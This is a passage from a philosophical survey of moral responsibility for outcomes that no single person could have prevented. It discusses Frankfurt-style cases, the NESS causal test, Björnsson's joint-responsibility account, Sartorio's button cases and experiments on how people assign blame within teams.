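In the reverse case, one person can cause the harm alone and another is ready to do the same. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, describe two assassins who want the same man dead. One can poison him in the morning, and the poison would kill him in the late afternoon. The other can shoot him in the early afternoon, will know by then whether he has swallowed the poison, and plans to shoot only if he hasn't. The first assassin poisons him, so the second doesn't shoot.

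The gunman resembles Black, the standby intervener in Frankfurt's story, because both make the result certain without doing anything to bring it about. But Black would have controlled Jones's decision, while the gunman would have left the poisoner alone and shot the victim. The poisoner could have withheld the poison, which is a robust alternative, so the principle of alternative possibilities does not excuse his act. He could not have prevented the outcome, however, because the victim would have died that day anyway.

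Van Inwagen proposed separate principles for outcomes in 1978:

- A person is responsible for a particular event only if he could have prevented it.
- A person is responsible for a state of affairs only if he could have prevented it from obtaining.

Van Inwagen holds that an event could not have had different causes, so a death by poison and a death by gunshot are different events. The poisoner could have prevented the death by poison and can be responsible for it. But the state of affairs *that the man dies* is the same either way, and the poisoner isn't responsible for it because he couldn't have prevented it.

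In *Reply to van Inwagen*, Fischer discusses a later wording, on which a person is responsible for a fact only if he at some time had the power to prevent it from becoming a fact. He calls this the "principle of possible prevention" and points out that it implies that a person with no alternatives is not responsible for any fact. It is also much stricter than the conclusion of van Inwagen's recent argument from advice, which requires only that someone at fault was once able to act otherwise. Vera could have stopped, so that argument leaves open whether the man's death is her fault. If Anton would have walked on regardless, the principle of possible prevention implies that the death is not her fault.

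### Missiles and assassins

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, give a case that supports van Inwagen. Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Another woman has a weapon that can deflect it to a less populous part of the city, but not away from the city, and she uses it. She may well be responsible for the missile hitting one district rather than another, but she doesn't seem responsible for it hitting Washington.

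Two other cases count against him. In one, Sam decides to kill the mayor and does so. His friend Jack had secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would have made him do it if he had wavered. Fischer and Ravizza think Sam is responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead, though he couldn't have prevented it. In the other, two assassins who know nothing of each other shoot a president at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. If the second assassin's shot excuses the first assassin, the first's shot equally excuses the second, and nobody is responsible for the president's death.

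The case of the two assassins seems to refute any rule that always holds other people's acts fixed, but it less clearly settles the girder case. Each assassin did something that would have killed the president without any help, while each passer-by failed to attempt a rescue that would not have worked without help. It is easier to believe that neither passer-by is responsible for the man's death than that nobody is responsible for the president's.

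Fischer and Ravizza's own account extends their idea of guidance control. For a person to be responsible for an outcome, it must come from a "responsive sequence". The process that led to the act must respond to reasons, and the process from the act to the outcome must be sensitive to what the person does. To test the second condition, we imagine that the person acted differently, while keeping the same kind of process from act to outcome and allowing no *triggering event* that didn't actually happen. A triggering event is one that would have started its own chain leading to the outcome, such as Jack's switching on the device.

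On this test, Sam is responsible for the mayor's death, because the mayor would have lived if Sam had not fired and the device had stayed off. The poisoner is responsible too, since the gunman never fired. The woman who deflects the missile isn't responsible for the fact that Washington is hit, because Elizabeth actually launched the missile and we have to hold the launch fixed.

This separates the cases elegantly, but it has trouble with the two assassins. Both shots happened, so if we hold the second fixed, the president dies whatever the first assassin does. Fischer and Ravizza reply in a note that when two chains of events produce the same death at once, we should "bracket" one when we test the other. This doesn't apply to the launch and the deflection, which belong to a single chain. Fischer and Ravizza leave the details for another time.

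How we bracket an act matters in the girder case. When we bracket an assassin's shot, we imagine one bullet fewer. But when we bracket Anton's walking on, we have to decide what to imagine in its place. If he isn't there, Vera can't lift the girder. If he helps lift it, we are letting his act vary freely, which credited Vera with a power that only the pair had.

### Avoiding a part in the outcome

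Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees ask whether a person could have avoided being *one of the causes* of an outcome, whether or not she could have prevented it. They begin with three conditions. A person is responsible for an outcome if and only if:

- her conduct resulted from an appropriately autonomous choice;
- her conduct was a causal factor in the outcome;
- she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

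Autonomy requires only that people can reason about means and ends and choose consistently, so even someone who gives in to a threat meets the requirement. A driver who hands his car to an armed man, knowing the man will use it to rob a bank, has chosen autonomously. His excuse is that he had no reasonable opportunity to refuse.

For causation, they use the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test from legal theory. A condition is a cause if it was necessary to a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the result. Suppose three people lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger, and two would have been enough. No one person's help was necessary, but each person was a necessary member of a pair that could have lifted the trunk. So all three helped to cause the rescue. The test also handles two bullets that strike a heart at the same instant. On Cova's account, neither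 shot seemed to *explain* the death, but under NESS each was a cause because it was sufficient by itself.

To say what counts as an opportunity, Braham and van Hees introduce the *avoidance potential* of an option. This is the number of feasible combinations of the others' actions in which the option would not make the person who takes it a cause of the outcome. They count a combination as feasible if it belongs to some equilibrium, a way in which rational people might play the game. On their full definition, a person is responsible for a state of affairs if and only if what she did was a causal factor in it and some *eligible* option had a higher avoidance potential than the one she took. "Eligible" means roughly what it did for Chevarie-Cossette, that she could reasonably be expected to take the option. Braham and van Hees leave it to a moral theory to decide which options qualify.

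Suppose two snipers aim at one victim, and the second is certain to shoot. The first also shoots, and the victim dies. If the first had held his fire, he would not have been a cause of the death, so holding fire scores 1 for avoiding being a cause, and shooting scores 0. He is therefore responsible, though he couldn't have saved the victim.

That count comes from their 2009 draft. The version published in 2012 uses a probability instead, which *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) misdescribes as, roughly, the probability that the act does not *result in* the outcome. On that description the first sniper would not be responsible, since the victim was going to die anyway. The paper also reverses the last condition, making a person responsible if she had *no* eligible option with a higher avoidance potential. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility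 for AI Systems*, correctly states the condition in terms of the probability that the act *causes* the outcome.

The girder takes two people to lift, so Vera's walking on was sufficient for the man's death and therefore a cause of it. If she had taken hold of the girder, she wouldn't have been a cause, whatever Anton did. On this test, walking on scores 0 and lifting scores more, so Vera is responsible for the death as long as lifting was eligible. The same is true of Anton. Both verdicts hold even if he was so callous that nothing would have persuaded him to help.

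One of Braham and van Hees's own examples suggests that this is too harsh. Joan hopes to go to a wedding with two friends. One has tickets for a Bob Dylan concert. The other prefers the cinema unless all three go to the wedding. Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend, and later hears that the wedding was wonderful. Braham and van Hees say that Joan can blame herself for missing the wedding but isn't responsible for the three friends not being there together, because that was never feasible.

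Strictly applied, though, their 2009 definition seems to make Joan responsible for the three not being at the wedding together. Her going to the cinema was enough to ensure this, and if she had gone to the wedding alone, she would not have been a cause of it. Her position has the same structure as Vera's.

The theory could instead require that the person was able to prevent the outcome, given what the others were likely to do. That would excuse Joan, and Vera if Anton was callous, but it would also excuse the first sniper, whom the theory was meant to hold responsible. It may be better to treat the cases differently, because the sniper does something sufficient to cause a death, while Vera withholds something that would have been useless by itself.

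The NESS test also treats a stubborn person differently from an immovable object. If a second, immovable girder had lain on top of the first, the man would have died whatever anybody did, and neither Vera nor Anton would have been a cause. Anton's stubbornness doesn't have the same effect, because the test takes into account everything he *could* have done, including things he never would have. This is the right way to judge Anton's responsibility, since his stubbornness is no excuse, but it is much less obviously right for Vera, who had no more control over Anton than over a second girder.

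### Herders, Jones and a bomb

Braham and van Hees apply their test to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders share a pasture. Each does better by grazing as many animals as possible, whatever the others do, and together they ruin the land. Suppose ten herders graze 100 cattle each, and 700 cattle are enough to ruin the pasture. No herder could have saved it by cutting back, since the other nine would still have ruined it. But any seven herds were enough to ruin it, and without any one of those seven, the other six would not have been. Each herd belongs to some such group of seven, so by their test every herder was a cause.

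Suppose that each herder could reasonably have halved her herd. Her 50 cattle would not have been necessary to any sufficient group, because six full herds plus her 50 come to 650, which is too few, and seven full herds are enough without her. Halving her herd therefore scores 1, grazing all 100 scores 0, and all ten herders are responsible. A herder whose family would starve if she cut back is not responsible, because cutting back is not an eligible option for her. On the same view, a Sunday pleasure ride in a petrol-hungry car would be treated differently from an identical journey that takes a woman in labour to hospital.

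The result depends on their assumption that some eligible restriction would stop a herder from being a cause at all. Suppose 650 cattle are enough to ruin the pasture. If she halves her herd to 50 and there are six full herds of 100 besides hers, the total is exactly 650, so she is still a cause. If she can't afford to cut back further, every option open to her scores 0, and the test clears her of responsibility even when she grazes all 100. This is a serious gap for a shared pasture, because the test depends only on whether someone is a cause, not on how much she contributes.

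According to its abstract, the published *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* also gives a verdict on Frankfurt's classic example. The reasoning about the snipers applies to Jones too. When he decides on his own, he is a cause of the result. If he had wavered, Black would have been the cause instead. Jones could not have prevented the result, but he could have avoided causing it, so he is responsible.

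But this works only if Jones could have chosen to waver. If Black acts on an involuntary twitch, Jones has no other strategy and is excused under the test. So the test, like Capes's defence of the principle, relies on the weak alternative that Jones could have avoided deciding *on his own*. The poisoner has a much better alternative, and the test is more convincing in his case.

Braham and van Hees admit that their use of the NESS test goes wrong when plans are conditional. The standby gunman's plan, to shoot only if the victim hasn't taken the poison, is sufficient for the victim's death, so under the test he is a cause of the death even though he never fired. To correct this, they look at the acts people actually performed and the order in which they performed them.

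Beckers, who wants a definition of responsibility that could apply to AI systems, adds a case about timing. Two snipers shoot at the same person, who collapses when the first bullet hits, so the second misses. The sniper who missed didn't cause the death, but a model that includes only the two choices to shoot leaves out the reason.

Beckers's most telling case involves a bomb that explodes if either of two switches is on. If the first switch is on, the second contributes to a working circuit only when it is off. An assassin controls the second switch and thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on the first. He turns his own on, so an explosion that was 60% likely becomes certain. His colleague leaves the first switch off, and the bomb goes off because of the assassin. Yet by turning his switch on, he lowered the probability that he would be a cause from 60% to 40%. If all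 that matters is minimising that probability, he isn't responsible for the explosion, which is absurd.

Beckers therefore considers the probability of the outcome before the probability of causing it. Someone who causes an outcome is responsible for it if she believed that another option would have made the outcome less likely. She is also responsible if she believed that another option would have left the outcome equally likely but made her less likely to cause it. Only the second condition makes ten members of a firing squad responsible when they are all sure that the prisoner will die whatever any one of them does.

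On this rule, Vera is responsible if she thought there was some chance that Anton would join in, because lifting would then have made the man's death less likely. If she was sure he wouldn't, the second clause still applies. Her responsibility now depends only on her own beliefs and on whether she was a cause, not on what Anton was really like. That is an improvement. The second clause works well for the firing squad, but anyone who thinks a hopeless attempt would have been pointless will doubt it here.

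### How people share out responsibility in a team

The philosophers' cases rely on judgements that psychologists can measure. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) starts from a real siege in London, in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. The post-mortem found that any one of three wounds would have killed him. The inquest found the shots lawful, but each marksman had helped to cause the death.

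Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure such shares in 2004. Let N be the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make a person pivotal. Her degree of responsibility is then 1/(N + 1). Each marksman gets 1/3, because two others would have had to hold their fire for his shot to be decisive. If a committee of eleven elects someone by 6 votes to 5, everyone in the majority gets 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, each gets 1/6, since five others would have had to switch. The shares needn't add up to 1. Vera and Anton would each get 1/2, because a change by one would have made the other pivotal.

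An earlier experiment, by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in 2010, had people in teams of four estimate the number of triangles in a figure. Players received less credit or blame the more changes it would have taken to make them pivotal. A 2012 experiment by Zultan and his colleagues suggests that people don't simply divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. To win, one of its teams needed players C and D to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. Participants blamed A more when C had succeeded than when B had, although the same number of players failed in both cases. When B succeeded, the team no longer needed A, but when C succeeded, it still needed A or B.

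In the 2013 experiment, 40 people recruited online judged teams on an imaginary game show, where each player had to click on a moving dot enough times. Participants first rated how critical player A was to each team's result. After seeing who had succeeded, they rated how responsible A was for the result, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". The players were good or bad at clicking, and none could influence a teammate, so the ratings concern responsibility for a result more than blame for a choice.

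In one set of four situations, A's success was always necessary for the team to win, and only the number of changes needed to make A pivotal varied:

| Changes needed to make A pivotal | Average responsibility rating (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Two | 48.0 |
| One | 57.6 |
| None | 82.1 |
| None | 90.0 |

Being pivotal clearly mattered, but players who were not pivotal still received substantial ratings. People don't seem to excuse a player just because, given how everyone else performed, that player couldn't have changed the result.

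Ratings also depended on how critical A was. In two team losses where A was equally far from being pivotal, A's average rating was 54.2 when the team could not have won without A's success and 31.4 when a teammate's success could have replaced it. In another such pair, the averages were 66.4 and 25.1. A model based only on whether A was pivotal had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings, and Chockler and Halpern's graded measure had a correlation of 0.77. Adding how critical A was raised these correlations to 0.89 and 0.90, respectively.

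The result closest to the girder case comes from teams in which everyone failed. A could have won the game alone if one success was enough, but could have changed nothing without the others if every player had to succeed. Participants still held A *more* responsible in the second case. Lagnado and colleagues think participants were judging how much the team needed A before anyone had played, and the man under the girder likewise needed both Vera and Anton.

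## Can people share responsibility for what none of them could have prevented?

If Vera and Anton were both callous, each seems to have an excuse for the death of the man under the girder. But the natural explanation for why nobody rescued him is that the two of them didn't care enough. Gunnar Björnsson bases his account of shared responsibility on such explanations in *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control* (2010).

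### Two lakes and two wells

In The Lake, Alice, Bill and Cecil each keep a small boat on the same lake. Each paints the boat and pours the leftover solvent into the water without knowing about the others. They all have some idea that solvent could harm wildlife, but disposing of it safely is a nuisance. The solvent stops micro-organisms from reproducing, and the fish starve. One dose would not have killed the fish, but any two would have.

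In Adam's Lake, a rare natural process in the mud produces just enough of the same poison to kill the fish. Adam recklessly adds his solvent, and the fish die.

The Well is a case about omissions. Hannah has fallen into an overgrown well and is clinging to a ledge. Eric, Fiona and George are in the woods, each believing that nobody else is around. They hear her cries for help and ignore them, thinking it may be a prank or none of their business. Hannah eventually loses her grip and dies. Any two of them could have pulled her up, but one person could not have. In Esther's Well, only Esther hears the cries. She ignores them for equally bad reasons, and she could not have saved Hannah alone.

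Björnsson reports that nearly everyone he has asked holds Alice, Bill and Cecil responsible for the death of the fish, while most people are reluctant to say the same of Adam. Similarly, he finds that the three walkers seem responsible for the fact that nobody saved Hannah, while Esther doesn't. Adam is still to blame for pouring the solvent, and Esther for ignoring the cries. This evidence is informal, but the contrast is intuitive.

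The pairs are a problem for the view, which Stephen Sverdlik defended in 1987, that shared responsibility is just a sum of individual verdicts. To reach those verdicts, we would ask what each polluter did, why they did it and how it affected the fish. The answers are the same for Alice and Adam. Both carelessly poured out solvent that became part of the poison that killed the fish, and neither could have saved them. If these facts settle the verdict on Alice, Adam must get the same verdict. So the difference must come from Bill and Cecil, who, unlike the mud, were careless people.

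Teamwork can't explain their responsibility either, since the three had no common plan and may even be enemies. Björnsson describes a version in which the third dose slows the chemical process and makes it slightly easier to disrupt. Given what the other two did, each polluter then made the death of the fish a little less likely, but the three still seem responsible for it. This counts against the idea, which he connects with Petersson's work, that each participant must at least have made the harm easier to bring about.

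Some readers will suspect that we blame each of the three people for the harm by mistake, because each was reckless, their combined recklessness caused the harm, and we want somebody to blame. Alice may also protest that it's unfair to hold her, but not Adam, responsible for the fish. Björnsson answers that luck often works this way. Of two equally reckless drivers, only one kills a child, because only one has a child run out in front of him. The comparison helps only partly, because the unlucky driver's own car kills the child, whereas Alice's bad luck is that her neighbours were as careless as she was.

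### Because they didn't care

To explain the verdicts, Björnsson uses what he calls the Explanation Hypothesis, which he and Karl Persson first developed for individuals. It is a hypothesis about how people judge. They hold someone responsible for an outcome to the extent that they take three things to be true of that person's motives, in a broad sense that includes values, preferences and emotional habits:

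- Motives of that type commonly explain outcomes of that type.
- Motives of that type tend to respond when people praise or blame one another for such outcomes. Compulsions and phobias don't.
- On this occasion, the person's motives are part of a significant explanation of the outcome, and the explanation is of the common sort.

The word "significant" is there because everyday explanations are selective. If lightning burns down a house, we mention the lightning but not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both.

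A good explanation of why the fish died is that Alice, Bill and Cecil didn't care what their solvent would do. Alice's indifference alone is a poor explanation, since the fish would have died anyway and it leaves out two people who did exactly what she did. Her indifference belongs to a good explanation only together with Bill's and Cecil's, and for Björnsson this is what makes the responsibility joint. In Adam's Lake, the matching explanation would be that Adam didn't care and the mud produced a poison, which sounds strained. It's more natural to mention the poison, and the mud as its main source.

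The explanation also has to work in the normal way. Suppose Dave finds out how little the three polluters care and poisons the lake himself to teach them a lesson. Their indifference is part of why the fish died, but they aren't responsible for the deaths. If George had been wearing headphones, or had set off towards the well and got trapped in dense undergrowth, his indifference would not explain why he never arrived, so he wouldn't be responsible. The same hypothesis therefore covers both ignorance and inability.

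It also makes the verdict depend on how we describe the outcome. The walkers' indifference is the obvious explanation for why nobody saved Hannah, but if we ask why she died, we are more likely to say that she fell into a well. Björnsson accepts that the walkers are clearly responsible for the fact that nobody saved her and less clearly responsible for her death, though Hannah's parents might not see the difference.

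Our expectations of people also affect which explanations seem good to us. When a child breaks an arm in rough play, someone who thinks mothers should be very protective is more likely to attribute the injury to the mother's lack of concern. Björnsson therefore suggests that a person really is responsible, and not just judged to be, if the three conditions hold given the *correct* background assumptions, including correct moral expectations. So before we can use the theory to settle whether people are responsible for, say, the conduct of firms they buy from, we need to know how much concern morality demands of customers.

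This raises the suspicion that the theory gets the explanation backwards, and that we cite the walkers' indifference only because we already blame them. Björnsson later replied that the same pattern occurs where nobody is to blame. For example, a barn door might have three latches, any two of which would hold it shut. If all three are open and the door swings open, it does so because the latches were open, but not because any particular latch was. This is a good reply for The Lake, but it does less to explain the contrast with Adam's Lake, because nothing in the barn door case corresponds to the difference between careless neighbours and mud. Our interest in holding people to account seems to explain that contrast.

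### Alice's contraption

Under Braham and van Hees's NESS test, all three polluters were causes, since each dose was a necessary part of a pair that was enough to kill the fish. Björnsson objects with a new version of the story. Alice keeps her solvent in a bucket and builds a device that will tip it into the lake if the concentration stays too low to kill the fish. Bill and Cecil pour in enough, so the device never tips it. Alice clearly isn't responsible for the fish's death. Yet her device and Bill's dose together were enough to ensure it, and neither was enough alone.

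Braham and van Hees can answer this as they answered the case of the standby gunman, but Adam is harder for them. His solvent and *part* of the poison from the mud were together enough to kill the fish, and that amount of mud poison alone was not. He could also have avoided being a cause by disposing of the solvent safely. So their test seems to make him responsible for the death of the fish, just as it makes Alice responsible in the original story. They could accept this, and some people will see no injustice in it, but then they have to reject the contrast Björnsson started from.

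### Involvement without control

For some years, Björnsson defended a stricter version of his earlier theory, on which a person is a fitting target of indignation over a bad outcome only if it happened because of *her* morally substandard will. Nobody in The Lake meets that condition, since the fish did not die because of any one polluter's carelessness. *Being implicated* (2021) replaced it with a weaker condition, on which the person's substandard will need only be *involved* in a normal explanation of the outcome.

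Björnsson's reason is based on what guilt and indignation are for. He thinks that caring about things is a skill and that bad outcomes give us feedback on it. A person is implicated in an outcome when the outcome is a direct lesson against caring as little as she did. Suppose Kim has been careless with money for years and can't pay for an expensive car repair. No single lapse explains this, because she would have been short even without it. The lapses together do explain it, and the lesson applies to each of them. Björnsson thinks the same structure is found in The Lake, in The Well, and in climate change, if we consider the many people who knew about the problem and did nothing.

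Under the weaker condition, people can also be responsible for an outcome that someone else would have caused in their place. Doug sells Adele a dangerous drug, which triggers a psychosis, and she drives off a cliff. If she had been on her way to a pharmacy with a valid prescription for the same drug, Björnsson thinks that Doug did wrong but isn't responsible for her death. If she had been on her way to other dealers, he thinks Doug is responsible, because her death then required someone to care too little about what the drug might do, and Doug was that person. Likewise, an engineer who designs a part for a landmine can't excuse himself by saying that others would have taken the job.

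In another case, a source that is normally very reliable tells a large group of people that a solvent is harmless, and they pour enough of it into a lake to kill the fish many times over. Adam knows better and pours some in as well. Björnsson judges that Adam isn't responsible for the death of the fish. So it matters whether the others were at fault, not just that they were people. It seems to follow that if Bill and Cecil had been innocently misled, Alice would not share responsibility for the death of the fish. That is strange, though no stranger than the difference between her and Adam.

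### Together they could have saved her

There is a simpler way to read the four stories. We could extend the principle of alternative possibilities to pluralities and say that people share responsibility for an outcome only if, *together*, they could have prevented it. The polluters could have saved the fish by keeping their solvent, and Adam could not. Any two of the walkers could have saved Hannah, and Esther could not. So the ability reading fits all four verdicts as well as Björnsson's theory does, and we need other cases to separate them. In these, the lake and the well are as before except for one change:

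| Change to the story | Could they together have prevented the outcome? | Does their indifference explain it in the normal way? |
|---|---|---|
| Dave poisons the lake to punish the polluters | Yes | No |
| A full tank of poison would have opened if the lake had stayed clean | No | Yes |
| A flood has cut off the well, unknown to the walkers | No | No |

Dave's case shows only that a shared ability isn't enough for shared responsibility, which is consistent with the ability reading. The tank case does test that reading. The tank is a larger version of Alice's contraption, controlled by a fourth person who wants the fish dead. Alice, Bill and Cecil pour in their solvent, the tank stays shut, and the fish die. The three could not have saved the fish, whatever they had agreed to do, but the fish died because the three were careless.

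This is a Frankfurt case with several agents. Björnsson thinks that a waiting backup doesn't excuse the person who did the harm, and the same reasoning would make the polluters responsible. That seems right, as it did for the poisoner. A defender of the ability reading can still say that the polluters could have avoided being the ones who killed the fish, but this gives up the claim that responsibility for an outcome requires being able to prevent it.

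In the flood case, by contrast, nobody could have reached Hannah, so the walkers' indifference doesn't explain why nobody saved her, just as John's laziness doesn't explain the child's death when there are sharks in the water. The ability reading and Björnsson's theory therefore tend to agree about failures to rescue, but they can disagree about harmful acts.

They also disagree about a case where the well has a winch beside it that any one of the walkers could have used alone. On the ability reading, each walker is individually responsible. In 2010 Björnsson predicted that we would still hold them jointly responsible, because naming Eric would single him out arbitrarily. Mentioning only Eric would be misleading, but he could have saved Hannah by himself and didn't bother, and it's hard to see why two other people's indifference should make him any less individually responsible.

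### Duties that only the group can meet

Björnsson does require ability for duties. *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014) revises his case The Lake so that the three polluters, now called Alice, Bertha and Claudia, learn that their solvent is killing the fish, which will survive if at least two of the polluters stop. If two are going to carry on, the third can't have a duty to save the fish, because she can't save them. But the three can save them together, and he thinks that together they ought to. Roughly, people share a duty to bring something about if they would bring it about, in a normal way, provided they all cared as much as morality can reasonably demand. They needn't act as a team. The three do their duty even if each stops polluting only to avoid contributing to the harm herself.

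People can share such a duty even when each has reason not to do their part. Suppose each of the three knows that the others refuse to stop, and that stopping alone would upset the ecosystem and kill the fish slightly sooner. Then none of them has a duty to stop, and each may even have a reason not to, yet they still share a duty to save the fish. Björnsson thinks this is coherent, though it sounds paradoxical, because their unwillingness doesn't cancel the duty. If they had all cared, they could have expected one another to stop.

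Björnsson points out in a note that the explanation "the fish died because they didn't care enough" has two readings. It can mean that each polluter cared too little, or that there was too little concern in the group as a whole. If Claudia did care, and kept polluting only because stopping alone would have made things worse, the explanation is still true on the second reading, but it doesn't implicate her.

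In the tank of poison case, the polluters could not have saved the fish, so they had no shared duty to save them. If they are nevertheless responsible for the death of the fish, a plurality can be to blame for an outcome without having violated any duty that it had as a plurality. One can also reach this conclusion by doubting that people who have never heard of one another can have a duty as a group. The obvious challenge is to ask, as Widerker does of individuals, what they should have done. Each of them should have disposed of the solvent safely, and each could have. Their blame therefore still depends on broken duties, but those duties were individual, and none was a duty to save the fish.

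### Should we let the others vary?

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, try to place the blame on individuals. In their version, three boat owners, Ann, Beth and Claire, keep using a hazardous paint until the lake's ecosystem collapses. Two of them would have had to switch paints to save it. On their view, Ann is to blame for the collapse if her lack of care *caused* it. This requires that a process connects her lack of care to the collapse, and that the collapse would have been less *secure* if she had cared. Security measures how much would have to change for the outcome not to happen. As things were, two owners would have had to care more. If Ann had cared, only one more would have had to, so her indifference made the collapse more secure.

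Ann can object that Beth and Claire were never going to care. If we hold their indifference fixed, the collapse would have happened whatever Ann did, so by the same test she isn't to blame. The verdict therefore depends on whether we hold the other people fixed, as it did for Vera and Anton.

Gunnemyr and Touborg give two arguments for letting the others' indifference vary. First, if Ann's defence works, so do Beth's and Claire's, and then none of them caused a collapse that their indifference plainly helped to bring about. Second, the three defences conflict, because Ann treats Beth's indifference as fixed and her own as a choice, while Beth does the reverse. They argue that because blame has a social function, we should be able to judge everyone involved from a single point of view that all of them could accept.

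Gunnemyr and Touborg's account improves on letting Anton's act vary freely, because it doesn't require that Ann could have saved the lake, only that her caring would have brought its survival one step closer. It also allows verdicts on individuals without reducing the group to isolated members, since the verdict on Ann depends on the fact that Beth and Claire could have cared.

The difficulty is with obstacles that aren't people. If we hold the mud fixed because it can't care, Adam isn't to blame for his fish, which is the verdict Björnsson wanted. But Frankfurt allowed readers to replace Black with a natural force. If we hold that force fixed too, Jones was certain to make his decision anyway, so by the same test he isn't to blame for it. To blame Jones, we must let the force vary, and then it's unclear why we shouldn't let the mud vary and blame Adam. Gunnemyr and Touborg allow that possibilities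 other than people's caring may be relevant, but they give no rule that separates the two cases.

### Two buttons

Carolina Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something without Causing It*, draws a more radical conclusion from a similar pair of stories. In the first, a dangerous chemical is leaking in a room at a plant, and the room will explode unless Rosa and Karl, who are in separate rooms, each press a button at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other, but both know what to do. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the room explodes. In the second story, Karl's room is empty. A safety mechanism should press the button there automatically, but the button jams. Rosa keeps reading as before.

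Sartorio's argument runs:

- Rosa is responsible for the explosion when Karl ignores his button.
- Her failure to press her button doesn't cause the explosion when the other button jams.
- If it doesn't cause the explosion then, it doesn't cause it when Karl ignores his button either.
- Nothing else that Rosa did or failed to do caused it.
- So a person can be responsible for an outcome that she didn't cause.

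Sartorio defends the first premise by arguing that if it were false, Rosa would be excused because Karl did wrong, and Karl because Rosa did, even though the explosion happened because both behaved badly. She thinks a jammed button is the sort of luck that can excuse someone, but another person's wrongdoing is not. The same reasoning counts against letting Vera and Anton excuse each other.

She defends the second premise by arguing that denying it leads to absurdity. Pressing Rosa's button would have been useless once the other one jammed. If Rosa's omission was still a cause, then so is a surgeon's failure to operate on a tumour that nobody could have removed, and in the end almost any omission will cause almost anything. Somebody who didn't carry an umbrella to work in Wisconsin would have caused a plant to die in Argentina, because the plant would have lived if she had carried one and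 someone else had been disposed to fly out and water it whenever she carried one.

The third premise assumes that Rosa's omission has the same causal powers whether the other button stays up because of Karl or because of a jam. Gunnemyr and Touborg would dispute this. On their account, Rosa's indifference can be a cause in Karl's case but not in the case of the jam, because Karl could have cared and the button couldn't. The drawback is that causation then depends partly on which possibilities matter for blame. Sartorio takes causation to be a natural relation that can serve as a basis for responsibility, and she would not want to build morality into it.

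Sartorio still thinks that causation is what connects us to outcomes. In *A good cause* (2023), she looks for the cause of a child's death in a variant of the shark story. Lazy decides not to bother saving a drowning child at the same moment that Sharky releases sharks into the water to prevent any rescue. Neither knows about the other. Lazy's omission doesn't seem to cause the death, since the sharks would have stopped him. Sharky's act doesn't seem to cause it either, since there was no rescue for the sharks to prevent. But if Lazy had tried to save the child and Sharky hadn't released the sharks, the child would have lived.

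She proposes that the cause is a *disjunctive* fact, one of the form "A or B". The child died because either Lazy didn't attempt a rescue or Sharky released the sharks. If neither had been the case, the child would not have died. A conjunctive fact, "A and B", could not be the cause, because a whole can hardly contribute to an outcome if none of its parts does. But a disjunctive fact can contribute even if neither of its parts does. If you were hoping for a red shirt and somebody gives you a scarlet one, you are arguably happy because the shirt is some shade of red, not because it is scarlet in particular. Likewise, the plant exploded because at least one of the two buttons stayed up.

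This gives Rosa and Karl a causal role as a pair, but it doesn't seem to explain why they are responsible. When the second button jams, the explosion also happens because either Rosa didn't press her button or the other one jammed, yet Rosa isn't responsible for it. So Sartorio needs to add that both failures were somebody's fault. Björnsson made the same point with the case of Adam and his innocent neighbours.

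### Does everyone have to be a cause?

Many philosophers want to keep the rule that nobody is responsible for an outcome without having helped to cause it. Christopher Kutz, their usual opponent, argued in 2000 that the airmen who bombed Dresden share responsibility because they intentionally took part in a common project, whatever difference each of them made. The raid would have destroyed the city without any one of them, but each may still have been a cause of its destruction. An outcome may not have to depend on each of its causes, as the two assassins suggest. Or it may have to depend on them only for exactly how and when it happened, and each airman did affect that.

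The rule also helps identify who is responsible when people have no shared intentions, as in The Lake, where nobody had a common project. When many boats independently fish out a sea, taking the fish may be the only thing that distinguishes the people responsible from everyone else. Suppose Debra lives beside the polluted lake and has never poured anything into it. She isn't part of the group that killed the fish, and the simplest explanation is that she had no part in killing them.

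Björnsson doesn't dispute that the polluters were causally involved, but he denies that causal involvement is enough for shared responsibility. If Alice had poured in a different solvent that was harmless by itself and only changed the chemical route by which the other two doses did their damage, it would not be clear that she shared responsibility for the harm to the fish. Someone who thinks causal involvement is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility can agree.

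Omissions are a harder problem for the rule. If Eric, Fiona and George had never gone into the woods, the events in the well would have happened in the same way, so the rule has to count staying away as a kind of involvement. In the plant case, the rule's defenders can say that each unpressed button was enough by itself for the explosion, so Rosa and Karl both caused it. But then they have to say that Rosa also caused it when the other button jams. To excuse her in that case, they need to find a difference other than causation between a careless colleague and a faulty button.

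The two approaches differ more sharply over people who join in but contribute nothing. Björnsson considers a man who joins a team engaged in genocide but is never called on to act. Anyone who requires causal involvement must say that the man is to blame for joining but not for the deaths, unless his joining encouraged the others. On Kutz's view, his willing membership may be enough for him to share the blame for the deaths. Björnsson leaves the question open, and his theory doesn't settle it. On that theory, the answer depends on whether the deaths happened because the people who joined cared so little about the victims, or only because the killers did.

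## When are people who are not organised able to do something together?

It seems obvious that Eric, Fiona and George could have pulled Hannah out of the well, since any two of them could have done it. But nobody had organised them, and it is hard to say exactly what "they could have" means for people with no common plan. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) gives a precise answer by applying the principle of alternative possibilities to groups. It calls any set of people a *coalition*, whether or not its members have met. A coalition is blamable for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it.

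To make "strategy" exact, they describe a situation as a *game*, which consists of:

- some people, each of whom chooses one action from a list;
- a set of possible outcomes;
- a list of *plays*, each of which pairs one choice by everybody with an outcome that could follow from it;
- a specification of which statements are true on which plays.

Their example has one player, a grandfather who can hide a gun or leave it exposed in a house with small children. If he hides it, his granddaughter lives. If he leaves it exposed, chance decides whether she lives or dies. So there are three plays.

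Let φ be a statement such as "the granddaughter dies". A coalition C is blamable for φ if:

- φ is true on the play that actually happened;
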